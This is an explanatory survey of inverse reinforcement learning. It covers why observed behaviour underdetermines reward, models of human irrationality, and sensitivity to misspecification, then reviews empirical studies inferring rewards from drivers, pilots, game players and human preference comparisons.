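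If a reward explains behaviour whenever it makes that behaviour optimal, there are far too many explanations. Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains careful and drunk driving equally well.

Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from other policies as clearly as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, also describes their preference for small rewards. In the driver example, the honking penalty must lie between 2 and 4. A rule that picks the penalty farthest from both limits gives 3, while one that picks the smallest penalty gives 2. The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule.

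Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating people from finding out what they want. A car that only has to copy a driver on the same roads can use any reward that reproduces the driving, but one that has to handle new roads or avoid the driver's mistakes needs a reward closer to what the driver wants.

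### Choosing among the explanations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had driving in mind as a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features φ might include speed, distance to the next car and whether the horn is sounding, and the weights w are unknown. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

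μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

lists the policy's feature counts. A policy with the same feature counts as the expert has the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. If the counts differ by a distance of at most ε and w has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

The algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights and repeats until the margin is below ε. The guarantee covers only the return, so the final weights may differ from the expert's.

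The guarantee also depends on the list of features. Suppose the list contains only travel time and the number of honks, and the expert averages 20 minutes and one honk per trip. A car that takes 20 minutes and honks once on a street where people are asleep matches both averages, even though the expert honked to warn a pedestrian.

Many policies can share the expert's feature counts. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one that is otherwise as random as possible, a method known as maximum entropy IRL. If actions have certain results, this gives each trajectory τ the probability

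P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where f(τ) is the trajectory's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the program compares the model's expected feature counts with the expert's, raises the weight of any feature that the expert shows more of, lowers the others, and repeats until the counts match. A reward of zero no longer explains everything, because it would make all trajectories equally likely.

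The simple formula causes trouble when actions have uncertain results. A common version just multiplies it by the probability of each outcome. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this tacitly treats the expert as myopic, meaning that they consider only the immediate reward. Maximum causal entropy, a later method, includes the future properly:

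π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)), with Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] and V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a)).

Q is the value of taking an action now, including what follows from it. The number β sets how consistently the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action.

Bayesian IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior P(R), which expresses how plausible each candidate was beforehand, and updates it with every recorded action:

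P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀|s₀,R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × …

Researchers usually model the probability of each action by assuming the person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. This model has the same exponential form as above, but Q is now the value of taking an action and then acting optimally from the next step on. A Boltzmann-rational driver might make a mistake at this junction but plans as if they will make none later, whereas a maximum causal entropy driver allows for their own later randomness.

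### One habit, three penalties

For a single choice between honking and silence, both models reduce to the same formula:

P(honk) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(g − h))),

where g is the benefit the driver perceives in honking and h is their dislike of it. Suppose recordings show a driver honking in 5% of encounters in which something blocks the way. Rearranging the formula gives h = g + 2.94/β, so the answer depends on what the designer assumes about g and β. The last two columns of the table show what a car would do if it used the inferred penalty and judged the benefit of honking correctly.

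| Assumption about the driver | Inferred h | Car's choice when a honk is worth 4 | Car's choice when a honk is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, perceived benefit 4 | 6.9 | Silent | Honks |
| β = 1, perceived benefit 0.5 (noticed little danger) | 3.4 | Honks | Honks |
| β = 0.5, perceived benefit 4 (less consistent) | 9.9 | Silent | Silent |

All three assumptions predict honking in exactly 5% of encounters, so comparing their predictions with the recordings can't distinguish them. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. With 10,000 encounters, the sampling error in h would be about 0.1 under each assumption, but the three estimates of h would still differ from one another by at least 3.

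Observing the drivers in different encounters would help tell them apart. If the true benefit of honking were 8 instead of 4, the first driver would honk 74% of the time and the less consistent driver 28%. The inattentive driver, who notices only an eighth of the benefit, would honk 8% of the time.

Even if the driver does honk 74% of the time, that doesn't determine the driver's reward. Another inattentive driver, with β = 8 and h = 0.87, would honk exactly as often in every possible encounter, because 8 × (g/8 − 0.87) equals g − 6.9, apart from rounding. With a crash penalty of 100, the first driver dislikes honking as much as a 6.9% chance of a crash, and the second as much as a 0.87% chance.

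### What a perfect record leaves open

Some ambiguity would remain even if the human model were exactly right and the recordings never ended. Cao and colleagues worked out how much, for people who follow maximum causal entropy. Given the policy π, the possible reward functions are exactly those of the form

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can assign any number to each state. If there are 10 states and 2 actions, for example, the reward function consists of 20 numbers. The policy supplies only 10, since the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 are free.

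The free part is potential-based shaping, with v as the potential and the sign reversed. An observer can't detect it, because it doesn't change the behaviour. From an action, the observer can infer the sum of its immediate reward and the value of what follows, but not how that sum divides between the two. For example, a driver who slows early before a crossing may enjoy driving gently or may want to avoid braking hard later.

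*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further ambiguity when the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. Behaviour then reveals only the average over outcomes. Suppose that a driver who overtakes on one bend meets an oncoming car 10% of the time. One driver values a clear road at +1 and an oncoming car at −9, while another values them at −1 and +9. Overtaking has an average value of 0 for both, so if staying behind is also worth 0, and setting aside what happens afterwards, both are indifferent to overtaking there. On a busier bend, with an oncoming car half the time, the averages are −4 and +4, and a car given the second reward would overtake.

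These ambiguities matter only when the car's environment changes, because all the remaining reward functions rank policies in the same order in the environment where the person drove. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the first can have any average value in the second. This result requires rewards that vary with the outcome.

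*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the basic result from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, which can include continuous speeds and steering angles. For a fixed environment and starting distribution, the expert's behaviour again determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert has no chance of reaching.

An expert whose choices are noisy reveals more about reward than a perfect one. If a driver always takes the best action, an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. If the driver sometimes errs, the errors also show how close the alternatives are in reward, provided that the noise has the form the observer assumes.

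### More environments and other evidence

Watching people in more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two people with the same reward function, but with different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification still fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the shaped rewards identical.

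A known end to the task can also help identify the reward if the reward stays the same throughout. Early actions depend on rewards far into the future, while actions near the end depend mostly on immediate reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which comparing the two identifies the reward up to a constant. The person must be able to reach every state, and different sequences of actions must divide the time between states in sufficiently different ways.

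Kalman raised the same question in control engineering in 1964, when he asked whether an observer could recover the weights in a quadratic cost, like the one for the swaying pole, by watching the best controller. Cao and colleagues show that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and some randomness in the control, watching the best controller under two different discount factors is always enough to recover the weights.

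On real roads, it's hard to change the environment without changing the reward. Driving at night, for example, changes what a driver can see, but it also makes honking more of a nuisance. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows both discount factors, which recordings of driving don't show. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can make the inferred reward inaccurate.

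Other kinds of evidence leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. People can compare two short clips of driving and choose the better one. Skalse and colleagues showed that if these choices follow the Boltzmann formula, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every possible step. Comparisons without noise give less information, because they reveal only the order of the clips. Inverse reward design uses another kind of evidence, a reward function that someone wrote.

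### Goals and mistakes

Observing the two horn drivers in more environments can't reveal how they differ, because they behave identically in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this problem into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

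Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner always connects them. For a driver who stops at red lights, the possible explanations include:

- The driver wants to avoid crashes and fines, and plans fairly well.
- The driver wants nothing, and stops out of fixed habit.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
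- The driver wants crashes and fines, and reliably chooses actions that prevent them.

Each explanation can reproduce the driver's whole policy, including what the driver would do in situations that nobody has observed. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does with this evidence, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some compatible reward function. Regret is the gap between the return the machine gets and the best return available.

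Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the habit explanation or the reward of 1 for every actual action. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Given any planner and reward that fit the driver, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a few more lines to write down either of these empty explanations, so they are among the simplest that fit.

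Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of behaviour needs more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, it would have to account for the fact that irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, because they also prove that reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given adds very little complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite. The proofs assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

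People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. Some of these are uncontroversial for driving. Nobody seriously thinks that drivers want to crash but keep failing to, so a designer can rule out the reversed reward. Choosing between horn penalties of 6.9 and 0.87 is much harder, because both are reasonable and the choice depends on how much danger the driver noticed. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would help, but the designer would still have to assume something about how looking relates to noticing.

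Another possibility is to learn the human model from data as well. According to Skalse and Abate's survey of earlier work, a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Actions, information and plans

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary ways a model of a human can be wrong. One is to misjudge what people can do. If an observer wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action, the observer will infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. For example, a driver with a broken horn never honks, so the formula's estimate of h grows towards infinity.

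Recognising actions in video requires further assumptions. In one example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reflects the pilot's values, but software that labels it as an action assumes that it does.

People may also know less than the observer thinks. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

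Long-term plans make reward harder to infer, partly because recordings are often short. A few seconds of footage from each of a thousand drivers shows many actions but few plans. Even a long recording can mislead. Suppose somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. The right model could score 100%, but small errors in its account of the plan might bring it below 99%, and a program that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong model. The mistake becomes visible only if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore it.

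Steinhardt and Evans work through an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days in which to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1 and later a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of something falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, the reward comes two days after the work, and R = 4. Working today is worth 4/3 − 1 = 0.33 to her. Working tomorrow is worth 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every day until the deadline, when she does the work because the alternative is to get nothing.

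Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two models of human behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, meaning that R was too small to justify the work. When she finished on the last day, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned almost to its starting value. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The first model couldn't represent someone who cares about a task but keeps postponing it.

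Predicting behaviour better would not fix every error in inferring reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many situations, yet most people would hesitate to offer him cigarettes on that basis.

### How much error the inference can stand

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several simulated biases in randomly generated tasks and a car environment. When the program had a correct model of a person's bias, irrationality sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves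 did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. The program infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model of human behaviour leave the inferred reward equivalent to the true one. A model of perfect rationality tolerates no such errors, but the Boltzmann model still yields the right best policy as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. The inattentive driver with a penalty of 3.4 breaks this condition when a honk is really worth 4, because honking is then the better action but the driver more often stays silent.

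Skalse and Abate also proved that a wrong value of β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is consistent with the horn table, where halving β raised the penalty from 6.9 to 9.9, because their result concerns the environment in which the driver was observed. A honk is worth 4 there, so both penalties rank silence above honking. They give different rankings only in the new encounters, where a honk is worth 8. If the program had also inferred the crash penalty, from recordings of both kinds of encounter, halving β would have doubled both penalties, to 200 and 13.9, without changing the car's behaviour. The designer prevented this by fixing the crash penalty at 100.

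Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the error. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a wide class of human models, including the standard ones, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of errors about how the environment responds to actions.

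Shaping explains how such a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose a person discounts with γ = 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99. The inferred reward may contain a shaping term of any size, because shaping doesn't change the behaviour that the observer's model predicts. If the potential is 1,000 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, a car trained with a discount factor of 0.98 gets a leftover reward of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in the left lane. That could outweigh everything the person cared about. Ruling out such large potentials would prevent this example, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. It is difficult, however, to ensure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

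They also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to an almost completely reversed reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how much reward is at stake. With β = 1, a driver who favours honking by 0.01 honks 50.25% of the time, and one who favours silence by 0.01 honks 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse them, but a car that acted on the wrong preference would lose only 0.01 per encounter.

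Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first show that when actions are continuous, for any set of recordings they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They do this by making the recorded actions far more likely within extremely narrow ranges, which barely changes the overall behaviour but dominates the calculation. Real people are unlikely to err in this way.

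For better-behaved cases they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred parameters of the reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires the probability of each recorded action to have a single, clearly curved peak as the reward parameters vary. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound.

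The horn formula shows when this bound is useful. Its curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of honking. With β = 1, this is 0.25 for a driver who honks half the time and 0.0475 for one who honks 5% of the time. Small errors therefore matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a driver honks in 1% of encounters, but nine in ten of those honks are accidents. Ignoring the accidents lowers the inferred penalty by about 2.3. If the driver honked in half of encounters and the same number of honks were accidental, the error would be about 0.04.

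Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds become very loose for people who plan far ahead. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound on D is 200, which is too large to be informative.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning. The experiments also included ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In each case, a model of the person that was closer to their actual behaviour led to a more accurate inferred reward, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

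Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. They add that two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders even when their parameters are close, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

The two sets of results are compatible because they differ in how freely the reward function can vary. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the program had to infer only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the inferred reward could not contain hidden shaping. Skalse and Abate's worst cases allow almost any reward function. A driving reward with a few well-chosen features and unknown weights is closer to the experiments, while a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation is closer to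 the worst cases. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other data, and using training methods that allow for errors in the reward.

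## Studies that infer reward from drivers, pilots and human raters

A reward inferred from a real person is hard to check because nobody can look up the true one. Most researchers have instead checked whether a program using the inferred reward behaves like the person. A few have studied people whose goal was known in advance, or asked people directly what they wanted.

### A highway, a helicopter and a city's taxis

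Abbeel and Ng tried their 2004 algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. The car went faster than all the other traffic, and it could only choose a lane or drive on the grass. A person demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car. The trained policies visibly copied each style, and the weights inferred from the nice style penalised collisions and leaving the road.

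The demonstrator had chosen each style beforehand, so the researchers knew roughly what reward to expect, which they wouldn't with recordings of ordinary traffic. The test was also easy because the features covered everything the styles depended on and the car was tested in the simulator where it had learned. The nasty style shows that a reward can be inferred correctly and still be a bad one to give a car.

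Researchers at Stanford applied the idea to a physical model helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a quadratic cost, like the one for the swaying pole, and wanted weights that would reproduce an expert pilot's flips and rolls. The algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so the researchers did part of the inference themselves. They adjusted by hand the weights for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, and the helicopter flew the manoeuvres.

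Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated several of the pilot's imperfect flights as noisy copies of one intended path. They estimated that path and trained the helicopter to follow it, and the helicopter then flew better than the pilot. This works for errors that vary from flight to flight, but a mistake the pilot makes every time looks like part of the intended path.

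Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL in 2008 on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The features included road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with about 72% for the fastest route. The drivers cared about more than time, but their preferences may have differed from their passengers', especially if they were paid by the mile.

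### Courtesy and selfishness in recorded traffic

Later studies looked at how drivers treat one another. Many use NGSIM, a US government dataset that tracks every vehicle on a stretch of highway, using video filmed from nearby buildings.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, asked whether drivers who change lanes care about the inconvenience they cause. They defined a courtesy cost as

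max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the best alternative),

where the best alternative might be that the first car isn't there at all. If a driver has a cost of 2 when undisturbed and 5 when someone cuts in, the courtesy cost of cutting in is 3. Making the other driver better off than in the alternative earns nothing.

One study used 153 lane changes from Interstate 80 in California, 100 to infer drivers' cost function with a maximum-entropy model and 53 to test it. One version of the cost function had features for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the other added courtesy. On the test set, the version with courtesy produced trajectories that were closer to the real ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

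Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets how much a person values someone else's reward compared with their own:

utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward).

Social value orientation is an angle that describes how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's. An angle of 0° is purely selfish, 45° weighs both people equally, and a negative angle means the person wants the other to do worse. Schwarting and colleagues inferred drivers' reward functions from NGSIM data and modelled each merge as a game in which every driver responds to the others. In 92 merges, they then estimated each driver's angle from their movements and predicted what they would do next.

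| Model | Prediction error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with one fixed angle per driver | 0.82 |
| Game with an angle that changes over time | 0.75 |

The study's main result, a 25% cut in error, comes from the last row. Part of that cut comes simply from modelling the merge as a game. The changing angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the selfish game.

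It is less clear that the angle measures how much drivers care about each other. In one merge, the estimate for the driver in the main lane went from selfish to more generous and back within seconds, as the driver dropped back and then closed the gap. People's values don't usually change that fast. The driver may have noticed the merging car late, in which case the angle partly measures attention. Schwarting and colleagues also found merging drivers more competitive than others (p < 0.002), but a driver whose lane is about to end has less opportunity to be generous.

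### Why better prediction does not settle the reward

A second study of lane changes, *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023), shows the difficulty. It also used maximum entropy IRL and NGSIM recordings, including some from Interstate 80, and added German highway data. Its extra feature was the unpredictability of nearby cars rather than courtesy. The study measured unpredictability by how badly an existing prediction program had just forecast each car's position. This feature also improved the fit, reducing the average error on the test sets by 5.86%, with improvements ranging from about 1% to 14% between recordings.

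Each team compared its feature with a baseline that lacked the other team's feature. A driver who leaves a large gap in front of another car may be courteous or may be wary of what that car will do, and both explanations can improve predictions. But automated cars built on them would behave differently. A wary car might cut in closely ahead of a steady, predictable driver, where a courteous car would still leave room.

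The inferred weights also call for caution because they can change greatly when one feature is added. Sun and colleagues fixed the weight for reaching the target lane at 1 in both versions of their cost function. When they added courtesy, the weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on jerk, which measures abrupt changes in acceleration, rose from 580 to 67,000. The weight on speed relative to jerk therefore fell by a factor of about 12,000. A designer who wanted to know how much drivers dislike jerky motion would get very different answers from the two versions, and both may omit other features.

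Testing on new recordings can show whether a model has merely memorised its training data. But as with the horn drivers, more recordings of the same kind can't distinguish between rewards that fit them equally well. A better test would be to watch people merge in front of a driver who is steady but in a hurry, because courtesy and wariness predict different behaviour in that case.

Sun and colleagues warn that IRL may give a good model of human drivers without giving what a car should optimise. When they gave their courtesy term a high enough weight in simulation, a car that was courteous to only one driver backed up to block a third vehicle so that the favoured driver could pass.

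### Following an automated car

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He (2023) studied how people drive behind automated cars. They used 264 cases of a person following a Waymo vehicle and 1,376 of a person following another human driver, all recorded by Waymo's cars. They sorted most of the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups, then applied IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns the long-term value of each action and calculates the reward from it. The state consisted of the driver's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

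Wen and colleagues measured how far the simulated gaps differed from the real ones. For non-aggressive drivers behind automated cars, the error was 0.204 with IQ-Learn and 0.273 with a standard traffic-engineering formula. For aggressive drivers, the errors were 0.212 and 0.259. These errors are probably a little too low, because the researchers used the test data to choose which trained version of each model to keep, and the test data contained only about 40 drives.

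According to the inferred rewards, non-aggressive drivers travelling at 12–16 m/s prefer a gap of 22–28 metres behind an automated car and 14–20 metres behind a human driver. The raw average gaps differ less, at 21.7 and 18.2 metres, and these drivers were also driving faster behind the automated cars. Measured in time, the gaps were almost equal, at 2.75 and 2.69 seconds. The inferred difference may still be real, since the reward function compares drivers at the same speed, but it depends more on the model than the raw averages do. For example, Wen and colleagues tuned the discount factor to 0.975 for non-aggressive and 0.99 for aggressive drivers behind automated cars, and theory suggests that small errors in this number can badly distort an inferred reward.

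People may prefer a longer gap because they dislike being close to an automated car or because they expect it to brake without warning, and we can't tell which from the preference alone. The expectation is a belief about the car, and it could fade as people get used to the technology.

### Inferring what people believe about a vehicle

Mistaken beliefs can make a person's goal look like its opposite. Suppose a driver on an icy road thinks the car needs 20 metres to stop, but it needs 40. The driver brakes 20 metres before a stop line and slides over it. A program that assumes the driver knew the true stopping distance will infer that they wanted to cross the line.

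Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They assumed that people follow the maximum causal entropy model, but plan with their own idea of how the vehicle responds. Their method first uses a person's actions on tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs that make those actions most likely. It then keeps those beliefs fixed while inferring the reward for a new task.

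This avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the known tasks supply information that behaviour alone can't. But one known task isn't enough. If a person is always heading for the same place, a belief that every button leads there would explain any action. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments also assumed that the person's beliefs were fairly close to reality.

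They tested reward inference on a 49-square grid, with a simulated person who had mixed up the direction buttons. Standard IRL failed to recover a useful reward, but succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. Learning the beliefs and the reward together worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The program was given the landing site, so it only had to infer the players' beliefs about how the game worked. The inferred beliefs matched a game that ran more slowly than the real one, which fits the players' tendency to crash as if they had underestimated gravity. The researchers built an assistant that replaced each button press with the action that would produce the movement the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. Their average agreement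 that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The assistant's success shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know how a system works but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. They didn't infer rewards from the twelve players, but Hong and colleagues later inferred rewards from players of the same game.

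Applying the method to driving would require tasks with a known goal, such as stopping at a marked line on several surfaces. The beliefs inferred from these tasks would help explain ordinary driving only if drivers still held them outside the tasks.

### When the demonstrators disagree

Most of these methods assume that everyone in a group shares one reward function. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined what happens when reward functions differ within a group. Koev trained three simulated drivers to cross a junction: a selfish one, a prosocial one that balanced its own progress against its effect on others, and an altruistic one whose reward depended only on its effect on others. Koev then gave IQ-Learn equal amounts of data from all three, without labels identifying the driver.

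Koev also tested a remedy in which the designer picks a target angle, similar to social value orientation, and the program shifts the inferred reward towards it.

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish demonstrator | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| IQ-Learn on the mixture | 18% | 24% | 58% |
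| IQ-Learn with selfish target | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| IQ-Learn with prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| IQ-Learn with altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% |

A policy learned from a mixture of reasonable and unreasonable drivers can drive unlike any of them. The policy in this study was hesitant and arrived in 24% of attempts, while the three demonstrators averaged 41%. In a simpler grid version of the problem, the policy stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when there was no traffic.

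Setting a target did separate the styles. With the prosocial target, the car's collision rate was two percentage points lower than the prosocial demonstrator's, but the rate varied by about that much between runs. All the demonstrators crashed so often that the results are weak evidence about real roads. Setting a target also brings back part of the original problem, because the designer has to define what counts as progress and what counts as affecting others, and then choose the angle. Koev sees this as an advantage because a regulator could inspect a choice that would otherwise be hidden in the training data.

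### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

A designer might avoid choosing one driving style for everyone by having each car learn from its owner. Basu, Dragan and others tested the assumption behind this approach in an experiment first published in 2017. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes the experiment in detail.

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In a second session they rode as passengers through four driving tasks, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. Participants rated each ride for comfort, safety, how much they would want it every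 day, and how similar it was to their own driving.

The researchers also scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front, how early the driver braked and how fast they turned. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the fifteen people preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants gave their top rating to the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style people thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant complained that a ride left more room than they would have left, but the ride was a recording of their own driving.

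The study is small, and most participants were aged 18 to 24. The simulator didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel hard braking. If they had felt it, they might have preferred even gentler driving. The statistical test seems to have counted each person's answers on different tasks as separate data points, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The effect was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the other two, people on average preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own.

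Even so, the experiment tests whether people want to be driven the way they drive, which the traffic studies leave out. IRL could recover exactly what people want when they are driving and still give the wrong reward for a car in which they are passengers. A driver knows when the car is about to brake, so can accept a smaller safety margin. Asking people to describe their preferences wouldn't necessarily help, since many would ask for a car that drives like them but be wrong about how they drive.

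Basu instead showed people two short drives, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature had mattered most to their choice. In simulations, the program learned the reward faster with the extra question than from comparisons alone.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Comparisons are useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers, assuming that people choose between clips according to the Boltzmann formula, with each clip's total reward in place of an action's value. The agent trained on this reward while people compared new clips of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about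 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

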